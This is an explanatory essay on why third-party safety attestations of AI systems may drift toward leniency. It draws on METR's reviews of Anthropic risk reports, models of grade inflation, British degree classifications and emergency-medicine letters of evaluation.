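# Why third-party safety attestations for AI systems may inflate over time

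## What a safety attestation says, and how it can stop saying anything

A safety attestation is a written statement by someone other than the developer about how safe an AI system is or how sound the developer's safety practice is. The assessor who writes it may be an auditor, a red-teamer (a specialist who attacks a system to find its faults), an evaluation group, a government institute or another AI laboratory. Customers, insurers, investors and lawmakers read attestations because they cannot examine the system themselves.

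People have long relied on similar documents about one another, such as recommendation letters, staff appraisals and university grades. In many places these became more favorable over time, until high praise carried little information. AI attestations are predicted to inflate in the same way, but this has not been established. The prediction rests on a shared arrangement in which the party being assessed (here, the AI developer) wants a good report, an assessor writes it, and a reader has to take it largely on trust.

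Readers' limited ability to check an attestation is partly unavoidable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details confidential, and that outsiders would need expert help to interpret the rest. Public documents rarely show the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. Developers who grant deeper access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts that the public seldom sees, and these developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessor's report.

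METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a short attestation in May. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but called the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". Anthropic had relied on an internal survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and to a summary that counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence, including METR's own tests, led it to agree.

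Read alone, METR's bottom line is an endorsement, but in the rest of the review METR reports that the developer had not made its case. METR could have left that out without writing anything false.

### Leniency, inflation and compression

Leniency means rating higher than the evidence warrants at a given moment. Inflation is a rise in ratings over time that better performance does not explain. Compression is the crowding of ratings into a few values, so that good and bad cases look alike. The three often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

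Leniency, inflation and compression are separate problems. An assessor who has always rated every system one step too high is lenient, but the ratings have not inflated. If the scale has room at the top, the systems still stand in the right order, and a reader who knows the habit can subtract a step. An assessor who starts out one step too harsh and drifts up to the accurate rating has inflated the ratings without ever being lenient, so a rise in ratings does not by itself prove that today's ratings are too high. An assessor who rates every system "adequate" year after year, whether it is excellent or dangerous, has compressed the ratings, though their average may be exactly right.

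Inflation eventually leads to compression on a scale with a top. The economists Chan, Li and Suen (2005) observe in *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* that no grade exists above A+, so rising grades must eventually crowd together there. Compression can also occur without inflation, since a rater can crowd grades at any point on the scale.

### How far an endorsement should move a reader

A rating is informative to the extent that reading it should change a reader's belief about what was rated. A small calculation shows how leniency makes a rating less informative. Suppose a strict assessor and a lenient one each review 1,000 AI systems, of which 800 are sound and 200 have a serious flaw. The strict assessor endorses 90% of the sound systems and 20% of the flawed ones, while the lenient assessor endorses 98% and 85%.

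| | Strict assessor | Lenient assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Sound systems endorsed | 720 | 784 |
| Flawed systems endorsed | 40 | 170 |
| Share of endorsed systems with a flaw | 5.3% | 17.8% |
| Systems refused | 240 | 46 |
| Share of refused systems with a flaw | 66.7% | 65.2% |

Before reading any attestation, the reader should put the chance of a serious flaw at 20%. An endorsement from the strict assessor lowers that to about 5%, while one from the lenient assessor lowers it only to about 18%. This is because the strict assessor is 4.5 times as likely to endorse a sound system as a flawed one, and the lenient assessor only 1.15 times as likely. A high endorsement rate for sound systems is not a problem. An assessor who endorsed 98% of sound systems and 10% of flawed ones would be more informative than the strict one.

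A refusal is informative even from the lenient assessor, since about two in three of the systems that either assessor refuses are flawed. Someone who audited only the refusals would find the two almost equally reliable. But the lenient assessor refuses fewer than 5% of systems, against 24% for the strict one, and so catches 30 of the 200 flawed systems, while the strict assessor catches 160. The share of correct verdicts also understates this difference. The strict assessor is right 88% of the time and the lenient one 81%, but an assessor that approved everything would be right 80% of the time.

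None of these figures can be calculated without knowing which systems were flawed, and often nobody knows. Entropy, a quantity from information theory, can be calculated from the ratings alone. It measures how unsure a reader is about which rating will come up. If every system receives the same rating, entropy is zero, because the reader learns nothing from a rating that was certain in advance. Entropy is one bit if raters use two ratings equally often, and two bits if they use four equally often. For any scale, it is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all the ratings, where *p* is each rating's share.

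The entropy of an assessor's verdicts is the most information they can carry about a system, but they may carry less. An assessor who tossed a coin would give verdicts with a full bit of entropy and no information about the system. The strict assessor's yes-or-no verdicts have 0.80 bits of entropy, of which about 0.28 is information about whether the system has a flaw. The lenient assessor's verdicts have 0.27 bits of entropy and about 0.03 bits of information. Between the strict assessor and the lenient one, entropy falls to about a third and information to about an eighth. A fall in entropy, which researchers can look for in recommendation letters, may therefore understate the loss of information.

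### Why leniency can grow

Raters usually have more to lose from being harsh than from being lenient. Franz (2007), in *Grade Inflation under the Threat of Students’ Nuisance*, modelled professors whose students pester them for better grades, and found that the threat alone can push grades up. A student with an undeserved A has no reason to complain, and the employer who later relies on that A has no say in the grade. An AI assessor is in a similar position. A harsh finding immediately displeases a developer who may decide on the assessor's next contract, while the harm from a lenient one, if any, comes later and falls mostly on other people.

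Contract terms can add to the pressure. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication and redact any part of the text. They report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. That is reassuring about this review, but the possibility of a veto can influence what reviewers write in their drafts, and readers never see the reviews that a company vetoes. The terms changed for a further review in November, when METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact.

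Cost alone would make assessors lenient, but they would become more lenient every year only if readers reacted to the leniency. Suppose assessors usually write "we found no serious problem" about sound but unexceptional systems and keep "we are confident that this system is safe" for the best. Some of them, to please a developer, start using the stronger sentence for ordinary systems. Readers notice and discount it. The weaker sentence now appears mainly in reports on doubtful systems, so readers begin to take it as a warning. An honest assessor who still uses it in the old sense will mislead them and unfairly harm the developer. To be understood, the honest assessor has to write "we are confident" as well, which makes the average attestation more favorable again without anyone lying at this step.

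Inflation would matter little if every assessor inflated their ratings at the same pace and readers knew it. Chan and colleagues compare grades with prices, which are meaningful only relative to the general price level. Inflation becomes a problem when the scale runs out of stronger terms, or when readers cannot tell which assessors have inflated their ratings.

*A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2007) formalizes the argument without assuming that readers are gullible. The 2005 working paper assumes that a school knows which students are good and which are mediocre, and whether it has a strong or a weak year. Employers see each student's grade and the school's overall share of As, but not the students' ability or the kind of year. They draw correct inferences on average and pay each graduate a wage equal to the productivity they expect. The school can give only As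 and Bs, and must choose between a large share of As, which would be honest in a strong year, and a small share, which would be honest in a weak one. It wants high wages for all its students, especially the good ones, and cannot commit in advance to honest grading.

In a strong year the school gives many As, and deservedly. In a weak year it does the same with probability

*p* = [π / (1 − π)] × [φ_F / φ_U] × [1 / (R − 1)],

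or with certainty if the formula gives more than 1. Here π is the chance of a strong year, φ_F and φ_U are the shares of good students in strong and weak years, and R is the weight on a good student's wage when a mediocre student's counts as 1. R has to be above 1.

Suppose a school has 100 students, of whom 60 are good in a strong year and 30 in a weak one. One year in four is strong, and R is 3. The formula gives one third, so the school inflates in a third of weak years. An employer who sees 60 As is then equally likely to be looking at a strong year or an inflated weak one. In the inflated year, half the As belong to mediocre students, so overall an A marks a good student three times in four. If a good graduate is worth 100 to an employer and a mediocre one nothing, a graduate with an A earns 75. In a weak year, inflating raises 30 mediocre students from 0 to 75, a gain of 2,250. It also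 lowers 30 good students from 100 to 75, a loss of 750 that counts triple, or 2,250. The school is therefore indifferent between inflating and not inflating, which keeps the rate at one third. If it inflated less often, employers would trust its As more and it would gain more by inflating.

The school would be better off if it could commit to grading honestly. Inflation benefits only its mediocre students. In strong years, its 60 good students earn 75 instead of the 100 they deserve, and in weak years the school gains nothing on balance from inflating.

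The formula also implies that praise is easiest to exaggerate when it is often true. If the same school had a strong year half the time, it would inflate grades in every weak year, and employers could learn nothing from its share of As. Chan and colleagues use this to explain why elite schools might exaggerate more. If the same logic applies to AI, real progress in safety would make lenient attestations more believable, and so more tempting to write. In the model, readers who take grades at face value increase inflation, and a heavier penalty for being caught reduces it.

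Recent British data loosely fit the idea that grades inflate less where overgrading is easier to catch. Freddie Pflanz compared subjects for the Higher Education Policy Institute, which announced the results in November 2026 in *Ten-year analysis finds striking differences in grade inflation across subject areas* (2026). According to Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation ‘weaker’ in subjects with more in-person exams* (2026), top grades rose less in economics and physics than in performing arts or computing. Chan and colleagues had expected physics departments to risk more by overgrading than sociology departments, because exams establish competence more easily in physics. But computing is also a technical subject, so the form of assessment may matter more than the field. Pflanz also found that grade distributions were converging across subjects, so some of the difference may come from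 subjects with fewer top grades catching up.

Exaggeration can also spread between schools. If student quality at two schools tends to move together, high grades at one make high grades at the other more believable, so inflation at one makes inflation easier at the other. When schools respond to each other with a delay, a single change at one leads to a series of rises. This is the closest the model comes to explaining why grades rise over time, since it mainly explains why they are too high at a given time. Yang and Yip (2003), in *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation*, also find contagion but trace it to free-riding, because each university ignores how its undeserved good grades affect the average quality of students with good grades. A wider gap in skill between students makes inflation worse in their model but makes no difference in Chan and colleagues' model, because there it raises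 the gain to mediocre students and the loss to good ones at the same rate.

Chan and colleagues extend their reasoning to auditors, who may declare a risky company healthy to protect a long relationship, which makes their approval of healthier clients less credible. The model fits AI assessors less well. It assumes that a school knows its students perfectly, whereas an AI assessor may be lenient simply because the developer showed it too little. Few AI assessors have also rated enough systems for a reader to learn what share of them they praise. Writing on VoxEU, a site for economists' policy columns, defenders of strategic grading accept that it distorts information but argue that it can lead schools to invest more in teaching, enough in some cases to leave employers better off. Applying that defence to AI would require evidence that easier praise leads developers to build safer systems.

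### Telling inflation from improvement

Ratings may also rise because the things rated have got better. Researchers have worked hardest on this problem with British degrees, which universities sort into firsts, upper seconds, lower seconds and thirds. *Analysis of degree classifications over time* (2026), by the Office for Students, England's university regulator, reports that firsts rose from 15.8% of degrees at 142 institutions in 2010–11 to 28.8% in 2023–24.

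To estimate how much of the rise in firsts the students' characteristics can explain, the regulator fits a statistical model that predicts each graduate's chance of a first from entry qualifications, age, subject, university and year of graduation. The analysts then take a recent year's graduates, change the graduation year to 2010–11 for all of them, and average the predicted chances, as Kua, Chen and Hagart describe in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Degree Classifications at LSE*. This average estimates the share of these graduates who would have received firsts if universities had still awarded degrees as they did in 2010–11. For 2023–24 it is 17.7%. The students' characteristics explain about 2 percentage points of the 13-point rise, leaving about 11 unexplained.

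The regulator accepts that better teaching could account for some of the unexplained rise, so "unexplained" does not mean "inflated". Bachan (2018), in *The drivers of degree classifications*, tried to narrow the gap by including staffing levels and spending on services and facilities, but about 10 points of the rise in firsts between 2007–08 and 2016–17 remained unexplained. Universities that taught better for the same money would still appear to be inflating grades. The regulator's *Sector-level analysis of degree classifications over time* (2025) also mentions changes to the algorithms that turn marks into degree classes as a cause.

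The baseline used to measure grade inflation can inflate too. During the pandemic, teachers rather than examiners set many school-leavers' grades, and the first of those students graduated in 2022–23. The predicted share of firsts rose from 15.5% in 2021–22 to 17.7% in 2023–24. So about a third of the recent fall in unexplained firsts comes from students looking better qualified on paper, which may be the result of generous school grades.

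Kua and colleagues also warn that chance can affect these estimates. They repeated the analysis for the London School of Economics, with about 5,000 graduates over eight years, and found an unexplained rise in firsts of 7.9 points. The standard error was 1.5, so the true figure could easily be 5 or 11. The regulator's 2018 and 2019 reports gave no margins of error.

Another approach is to compare ratings with a test that the raters do not control. Horn (2026), in *High grades are presumably the goal. So why is everyone freaking out?*, points out that average grades in American high schools rose from 2.68 in 1990 to 3.11 in 2019, on a scale that normally ends at 4, while scores on national tests have more recently stagnated or fallen. *Is the Sky Falling?* (2013) proposes judging grades by their signalling power, meaning how well they still indicate what parents, employers and colleges want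 to know. It analyzed four national samples and found that in the decades after 1972, grades rose in high schools but generally fell at four-year colleges, so a rise at one level need not extend to the next.

Measuring entropy would not have revealed the British rise in firsts. The entropy of the four degree classes, calculated from the regulator's published shares, was 1.63 bits in 2010–11 and 1.64 bits in 2023–24. Firsts had been rare, so their growth spread degrees more evenly across the scale, even though the lower classes shrank. Any inflation in that rise therefore occurred without compression.

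Running the British test on AI attestations would require an equivalent of entry qualifications, namely a measure of each system's safety that does not come from the assessors. It would also require many attestations. With fifty in each of two periods, about half of them favourable, the standard error on any change in the favourable share is ten percentage points. For now there are mostly single cases, and these settle little, as METR's reviews show. In May, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it called the catastrophic risk from newer models low and thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The verdict had become less favourable, but the models were different, and a reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether the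 risk had grown or METR had become stricter.

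## Recommendation letters, and the standardized letter that emergency medicine built to replace them

A narrative recommendation letter is free prose in which a teacher or employer vouches for an applicant. The applicant usually picks a writer who is likely to be kind. The writer gains nothing from candour, and a harsh letter can damage a student's career. Nearly all letters are therefore positive, and readers have to compare degrees of praise. Coates, in *Choosing the Right Resident* (2019), describes how directors of American hospital training programmes spend hours on the hidden meanings of adjectives, reading "good" as a bad sign and "solid" as a worse one.

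A recommendation letter can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. The writer can praise a student's kindness and leave out the student's poor judgement in an emergency, and the reader can't tell that anything is missing.

Applicants may also choose which letters to send. Grall, Hiller and Stoneking (2014), in *Analysis of the Evaluative Components on the Standard Letter of Recommendation (SLOR)*, note that a student may hold back a letter from a hospital that graded them poorly, that a doctor may decline to write one, and that deans' offices have withheld unflattering ones. This filtering produces high ratings even when letter writers aren't lenient. If every writer rated students accurately but no student sent a letter ranking them in the bottom third, half of the letters readers received would rank a student in the top third.

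Writers become less candid when the applicant may read the letter. American law lets students see letters in their files unless they waive the right. In *Letters of Reference*, Ceci and Peters (1984) found that professors wrote more favourably about students who could read their letters. Applicants to emergency medicine frequently waive the right, according to Grall and colleagues. AI assessors cannot count on the same confidentiality, because developers read their reports.

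Even so, letters carry some information. *A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) found that letters modestly predicted later performance. When added to test scores and earlier grades, letters did little to improve predictions of future grades, but they did help predict who would finish a degree. A meta-analysis from Massey University in New Zealand found that structured references, in which every referee answers the same questions, were more valid than unstructured ones. METR's reviews of Anthropic are written in free prose, so emergency medicine's switch from prose letters to a standardized form is a useful comparison.

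### Four versions of one form

American medical students who want to train in emergency medicine first spend a few weeks working in an emergency department, often at more than one hospital, and collect letters from the doctors there. Training programmes, known as residencies, then rank the applicants they want, the applicants rank the programmes, and a national system called the Match pairs them up.

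In 1995 the Council of Residency Directors in Emergency Medicine (CORD) set up a task force to replace narrative letters with a form that was shorter and easier to compare. *A 30-year History of the Emergency Medicine Standardized Letter of Evaluation* (Hegarty, Hegarty and colleagues, 2025) describes the result. Writers rated an applicant's commitment, work ethic, clinical planning and personality. They also gave an overall assessment and estimated where the applicant would stand on their programme's rank list. Every writer had to answer every question, which made it harder to leave out a weakness.

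Grall and colleagues recall that one aim of the form was to discourage an "upward creep of superlatives", but its own scale consisted largely of superlatives. The lowest rating a writer could give for work ethic was "good", below "very good", "excellent" and "outstanding". The rank-list estimate was defined more concretely. According to ALiEM, an education site for emergency doctors, "very competitive" meant that a programme with X training places expected to put the applicant among the first 2X names on its list.

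By 2011–12 few writers used the lower half of the scale. Grall and colleagues analyzed 1,457 letters about 917 applicants to three programmes at the University of Arizona. In the overall assessment, 33% of ratings were "outstanding", 45% "excellent", 19.5% "very good" and 2.5% "good". Of 1,451 ratings of how well applicants got on with other people, one was "poor".

For the 2012–13 season, CORD renamed the document an evaluation instead of a recommendation. It removed the question about personality, replaced most adjectives with comparisons to peers, and gave writers numeric bands such as "top 10%" for estimating an applicant's place on the rank list. Writers had to state whether they sat on the committee that drew up the list and limit their comments to 250 words.

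In its instructions to writers, *The Standardized Letter of Evaluation (SLOE)*, CORD also requires them to report in every letter how many applicants they placed in each band the year before. A reader can then discount praise from a hospital that puts half its students in the top tenth. But like the employers in the model by Chan and colleagues, the reader still cannot tell whether the hospital was generous or had unusually good students.

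Some writers altered the form, which made their letters harder to compare with others. In 2016 CORD moved the form to a website where writers couldn't change the questions. The site stored the letters in a national database, which lets researchers study even those that applicants never sent.

Ratings came down over these years. Coates reports that writers placed 40% of applicants in the top 10% in 2011–12, and 18% in 2016–17. Jackson, Bond and colleagues (2019), in *Emergency Medicine Standardized Letter of Evaluation (SLOE)*, analyzed 6,715 letters from the first season of the electronic form and likewise found ratings better spread across the bands. So a profession can reduce leniency quite quickly. The comparison does not show which change lowered the ratings, because CORD changed the wording, locked the form and trained writers all within a few years. Coates gives much of the credit to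 a growing group of experienced, trained writers.

The 2022 version partly returned to fixed standards. Writers now judge whether a student is fully, mostly or not yet ready to be trusted with five clinical tasks, regardless of what other students can do. They score seven professional qualities from 1 to 5, predict how much guidance the student will need during training, and estimate the student's place on the rank list. CORD dropped the overall ranking against peers. In *The SLOE 2.0 becomes the subjective letter of evaluation*, Golden, Li and Stull (2023) objected that the new version relied on subjective judgements that depend on the programme.

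A fixed standard lets a writer honestly pass every competent student, but it doesn't distinguish well between students if most of them pass. *eSLOE 2.0* (Bord, Karl and colleagues, 2025) found that writers judged between 45% and 72% of students fully ready, depending on the task, and almost all the rest mostly ready. That may be enough for a hospital that wants to know whether a new doctor can safely start work, but a hospital that has to choose among several hundred applicants needs more.

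### High ratings that stay spread out

Bord and colleagues studied 11,789 letters about 6,543 applicants from the first two seasons of the new form, 2022–23 and 2023–24. Writers expected the applicant to land in the top tenth of their rank list in 20.5% of letters, the rest of the top third in 37.2%, the middle third in 31.6% and the lower third in 10.0%. Taken literally, the labels imply shares of 10%, 23.3%, 33.3% and 33.3%. The top band therefore held about twice its implied share, and the bottom band held less than a third of its implied share.

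These figures have hardly moved since 2016. Because every letter must include the department's ratings from the previous year, Mannix, Beardsley and colleagues (2024), in *Emergency Medicine Clerkship Grading Scheme, Grade, and Rank-List Distribution*, could recover the ratings given by 264 departments from applications to two programmes. The shares were 17.6%, 36.5%, 34.1% and 11.8%, compared with 18%, 37%, 35% and 10% in 2016–17. Departments reported these numbers themselves, and some may have made mistakes, but the match is close enough to suggest that the letters have stayed lenient without inflating further.

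Orthopaedic surgeons adopted a standardized letter in 2017 with less success. *How Prominent Are Gender Bias, Racial Bias, and Score Inflation* (Burkhart, Lavu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies of orthopaedic letters. The two that counted "top 10%" ratings found shares of 36% and 42%. The 36% comes from *More Than One-third of Orthopaedic Applicants Are in the Top 10%* (Pacana, Thier and colleagues, 2021), which examined 1,207 letters to one programme and found another 51% in the rest of the top third. Orthopaedic writers also give percentile scores, which should average about 50 if the people they rate are typical of the comparison group. *When (Almost) Everyone is Above Average* (Inclan, Cooperstein and colleagues, 2020) examined 497 letters and found averages ranging from 87 for patient care and procedures to 91 for commitment to the specialty.

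The two specialties differ in who may write the letter. Only emergency medicine faculty may complete CORD's main form, and CORD encourages departments with many students to write as a group. The American Orthopaedic Association's *Electronic Standardized Letter of Recommendation (eSLOR)* explains that in orthopaedics the applicant requests the letter, and any board-certified or board-eligible surgeon with useful information may complete the form. Orthopaedic applicants therefore still choose their writers, even though the questions are standardized.

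The pandemic created something close to a test of this. Students could not travel to other hospitals, so CORD let doctors in other specialties write letters on a version of the form. Gowman, Dazzo and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Non-Uniform Grade Distribution*, collected 270 of these letters at one programme in 2020–21. These doctors placed 61.9% of students in the top tenth and 95% in the top two bands. On qualities such as knowledge and reliability, they put nobody in the bottom third.

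Gowman and colleagues point out that students could choose these writers, but not the writers of the main letter. The outside doctors also had little experience with the form and may have felt sorry for students whose plans the pandemic had upset. The study cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that a form that had produced fairly spread-out ratings from one group of writers produced tightly clustered ones from another.

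Entropy, the measure of how unsure a reader is about which rating will come up, puts these cases on one scale.

| Letters | Top band | Second band | Lower bands | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine bands, used as labelled | 10% | 23.3% | 66.7% | 1.88 |
| Arizona applicants, 2011–12, Grall and colleagues | 33.0% | 45.0% | 22.0% | 1.64 |
| National database, 2022–24, Bord and colleagues | 20.5% | 37.2% | 41.6% | 1.86 |
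| Orthopaedics, 2018, Pacana and colleagues | 36.2% | 51.3% | 12.5% | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| Outside doctors, 2020–21, Gowman and colleagues | 61.9% | 33.1% | 5.0% | about 1.2 |

The last two entropies are approximate because the published figures do not show exactly how writers divided their ratings among the lower bands. The questions also differ. Arizona's letters used adjectives, the national figures concern places on a rank list, and the orthopaedic scale had five bands. The outside doctors compared each student with everyone they had taught in the past few years, and their top band was described as "star student, chief resident potential".

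The ratings in the national letters are clearly too high for their labels, but their entropy is almost the same as if they had followed the labels exactly. Entropy depends only on how many ratings fall in each band, not on which band is which, so swapping "top 10%" and "lower third" on every letter would leave it unchanged. Ratings can therefore shift upward while staying spread out, as British degrees did.

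If all the letters described one pool of applicants, a reader who took "top 10%" at face value would be right at most 49% of the time with letters in the national database, because only 10 of every 20.5 such ratings could be correct. The ceiling would be 28% for Pacana's orthopaedic letters and 16% for the outside doctors' letters.

The comparison pool varies in practice. Each emergency department estimates a student's place on its own list, and may well prefer students it has worked with to strangers. One excellent student may earn "top 10%" from three departments, and a famous programme may attract applicants who are better than average. Burkhart and colleagues call the orthopaedic shares mathematically impossible, but this is true only if the letters cover everyone in the comparison. Still, a popular programme or a few brilliant students are unlikely to explain a figure as high as 62%.

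### Strict and lenient hospitals

Entropy also fails to detect disagreement between raters. Suppose half of all letters come from hospitals that use the bands as labelled, and half from lenient hospitals that put 40% of students in the top band, 40% in the second, 15% in the third and 5% in the last. The entropy is 1.88 bits at the strict hospitals and 1.68 at the lenient ones. The pooled letters have an entropy of 1.98 bits, higher than either group alone. This makes the ratings look more informative, but a reader who doesn't know which hospitals are lenient learns less from each letter.

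*Hawks and Doves in Standardized Letters of Evaluation* (Shappell, Hegarty and colleagues, 2024) studied 20,407 letters from 2016 to 2021, all from institutions that wrote at least ten a year. It used each institution's overall comparisons with peers to class it as neutral, a "dove" that rated high, or a "hawk" that rated low. Between 35% and 50% of institutions were neutral, depending on the year. Most of the others were doves, and only a few were hawks. Fewer than half followed CORD's guidelines closely in any year, and most gave too few lower-third ratings.

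CORD publishes these guidelines but does not enforce them, unlike the US Army, which caps the share of top ratings that a senior officer may give. The 2022 form has the same weakness. CORD tells writers that their scores for professional qualities should form a bell curve over the year, but Bord and colleagues found that writers gave 82% to 86% of students a 4 or 5 out of 5 on every quality.

This happens partly because many writers have had no formal training in writing these letters and seldom consult the guidelines, as Mannix and colleagues note. But writers who know the guidelines also break them. *A Comparison of Standardized Letters of Evaluation for Emergency Medicine Residency Applicants* describes a survey by Pelletier-Bui and colleagues in which most writers did not follow the guidelines strictly and cited a fear that a weak evaluation could keep an applicant from getting a training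 place.

The fear has some basis. *Lower-third SLOE Rankings Impede, but Do Not Prevent, a Match* (Hansroth, Davis and colleagues, 2020) followed 781 applicants to one programme, of whom 277 had at least one lower-third rating. The odds of getting into emergency medicine were 79% lower for those 277 than for the other applicants. A second lower-third rating made no clear further difference, which suggests that readers treat the first as a warning sign. Applicants with low ratings were probably weaker in other ways too, so the rating itself may not explain the whole difference.

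CORD tries to reassure letter writers that an applicant in the lower third "will likely match". This would be easy to believe if all hospitals used the bands as labelled, because a third of applicants would get that rating. But only about a tenth of letters now give it, so readers reasonably take it as a sign of trouble, and a hospital may harm its own students if it is the only one following the rules. The discounting spiral therefore also operates at the bottom of the scale. Hegarty and colleagues cite one study suggesting that following the standards is unlikely to raise applicants' risk of failing to match. Writers may therefore overestimate the danger, but an individual writer has little reason to check.

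Coates describes a further conflict in that the doctor who runs the students' placement often writes their letters while also teaching and advising them. Coates concludes that such doctors have a duty to report accurately to their own programmes and to colleagues across the country. They also have some practical reason to do so, because the people who write these letters also read them. A department that exaggerates will receive exaggerated letters from others, and may gain a reputation for it. An AI developer's customers seldom write attestations, so this pressure is likely to be weaker for AI attestations.

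### What went with lower ratings

Within emergency medicine, inexperience is the factor most consistently linked to higher ratings. Grall and colleagues cite a study by Beskind and colleagues in which less experienced writers were more likely to call a student "outstanding" and "very competitive". Hegarty and colleagues report newer data in which writers of few letters gave higher average ratings than writers of many, whether they wrote alone or in groups. Someone who has rated hundreds of students has a better idea of what an ordinary one looks like, and may also have more of a reputation to protect.

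*Variability in Standardized Letters of Evaluation* (Gore, Hegarty and colleagues, 2026) compared letters by emergency doctors at hospitals with and without their own training programme. It covered 3,687 letters from the 2022–23 season, only 161 of them from hospitals without a programme. Doctors at those hospitals predicted that 51% of students would need only minimal guidance, against 34% at the training hospitals, and gave 71% of students top marks for work ethic, against 50%. Both groups of doctors judged 52% of students fully ready for practical procedures. The study excluded anyone who had written fewer than five letters the year before, so complete unfamiliarity with the form cannot explain the differences. It did not check whether the students were alike.

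Orthopaedics is a counter-example. Pacana and colleagues found no important difference in overall scores between department heads or programme directors and other surgeons, or between writers at the student's own hospital and elsewhere. They advise readers to stop giving senior writers extra weight. However, an orthopaedic department head may write few letters and so have little practice in rating. Experience may also make little difference once nearly all ratings in a specialty are high.

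Emergency medicine increasingly uses group letters, in which several faculty members agree on the ratings, much as panels of managers in companies compare their staff ratings. Programme directors trust group letters more than letters by individuals, who give slightly higher ratings on average. But Hegarty and colleagues note that this gap shrinks, and on some items reverses, when the individual author is the doctor in charge of the students' placement. Much of the apparent benefit of a group may therefore come from including an experienced rater. A group also makes it harder for a student to choose a generous doctor.

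Burkhart and colleagues recommend group letters for orthopaedics, and would also print the average and spread of each writer's scores beside the letter. Like CORD's yearly profile, these figures would help the reader even if no writer changed their behaviour. Most AI assessors have written too few reports for their averages to be useful.

The most recent changes were to the website. For 2024–25, CORD preset every score for professional qualities to 3 out of 5, so that a writer had to move it up or down, and added a pop-up message asking writers to justify extreme scores. Top scores became less common, but nobody can say how much each change contributed because CORD made them together.

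Lower scores are not necessarily better. A busy writer who leaves the 3 in place lowers the average but tells the reader nothing about the student. The warning also applies to the lowest scores, which writers already hardly used. CORD makes the same request of outside doctors, who must explain a score at either end of the scale in their comments. A writer can avoid the extra work by choosing 4 for everyone, which would move the crowding from the top of the scale to just below it. To know whether the change helped, researchers would have to check whether the new scores predict later performance better than the old ones.

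Milder wording can make criticism easier to give. On earlier versions of the letter, writers with doubts could say that a student would need "more guidance than peers". In 2022 CORD split this answer into "moderate" guidance, with a note that no major issues were expected, and "most" guidance, with a note that the student had the potential to succeed. Writers chose one of these two answers in 15.6% of letters, more often than they had chosen the old one. Bord and colleagues suspect that the milder wording made doctors more willing to express a doubt, but they acknowledge that applicants may also have become weaker as the specialty became less competitive.

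### Whether the ratings are right

Perhaps most applicants deserve their high ratings. Bord and colleagues argue that students are probably at their best in the final year of medical school, when they have chosen a specialty and often worked in several emergency departments. High scores may then describe them more accurately than a forced spread would. This argument is persuasive for questions with a fixed standard, since every student could be able to take a patient's history. It does not work for bands that compare students with one another, because the share of students in each band should stay the same even if all of them improve.

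Inclan and colleagues compared orthopaedic ratings of medical knowledge with national licensing exam scores and found correlations of only 0.08 for the first exam and 0.10 for the second. Exam scores therefore account for 1% or less of the variation in the ratings. Ratings of research had a higher correlation, 0.3, with the number of publications. Exams do not capture everything that a surgeon means by knowledge, and ratings bunched in a narrow range weaken any correlation. Still, the writers' ratings matched the applicant's record most closely on publications, which a reader could have looked up.

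The evidence on bias is mixed. OrthoBuzz's *“Inflation” and Bias in Letters of Recommendation* (2020), a post on an orthopaedics blog, reports a comparison of the words surgeons used to describe applicants. In narrative letters, surgeons used words such as "outstanding" slightly more often for women than for men. They also used such words more often for white applicants than for applicants from groups underrepresented in orthopaedics, whom they more often praised for hard work. Neither difference appeared in standardized letters. Burkhart and colleagues found no consistent bias against women or racial minorities across the orthopaedic studies. In emergency medicine, however, Hegarty and colleagues conclude from several studies that both sex and race influence some parts of the form.

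Compressed scores make this comparison harder to interpret. When nearly everyone scores about 90, groups cannot differ by much, so the absence of a gap may only mean that the ratings don't distinguish between applicants. If a form gets writers to use the whole scale, differences due to prejudice can show up more clearly, as can differences in merit. Inclan and colleagues did find small gaps even in compressed scores, all in favour of women. The largest was in communication, where women averaged 90.6 and men 86.9.

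From early on, selection committees read the standardized letter faster than narrative letters and agreed more about what it meant, according to the research that Hegarty and colleagues review. Faculty also largely agree on how competitive a given letter makes an applicant. This agreement shows that readers understand a letter in the same way, but it could still mislead them all.

Evidence that the letter predicts how good a doctor someone becomes is recent and thin. In 2019 Coates knew of no definitive data on the question. The studies published since then have been small, and some used unvalidated outcome measures. Hegarty and colleagues summarize the best evidence, which is national data presented at a 2025 conference. An algorithm turned each applicant's letters into a single score for competitiveness. Applicants with higher scores later received better ratings as trainees, at both the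 first and the last assessment, and were more likely to complete their training.

Those later ratings also come from senior doctors, who may be lenient and may remember the letters that got a trainee hired. Completing the training is a more objective outcome, but a crude one. The data can include only applicants who won a place, which probably makes the letters look less predictive than they are. The algorithm combined many answers, so its success does not show that a "top 10%" answer means much on its own.

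## Performance appraisals: the purpose of a rating, accountability and calibration panels

Managers usually keep working with the staff they appraise, whereas a doctor who writes a recommendation letter usually sends the student on to someone else. An appraisal may determine next year's pay or only guide an employee's training. The task is much the same in both cases, so researchers can vary what a rating is used for and see whether the rating changes.

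### What depends on the rating

In 1951 Taylor and Wherry predicted that managers would rate more leniently for pay and promotion than for research or staff training. About half of the later studies supported this prediction. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) pooled 22 studies, with a total sample of 57,775, in which researchers had varied the purpose of the rating.

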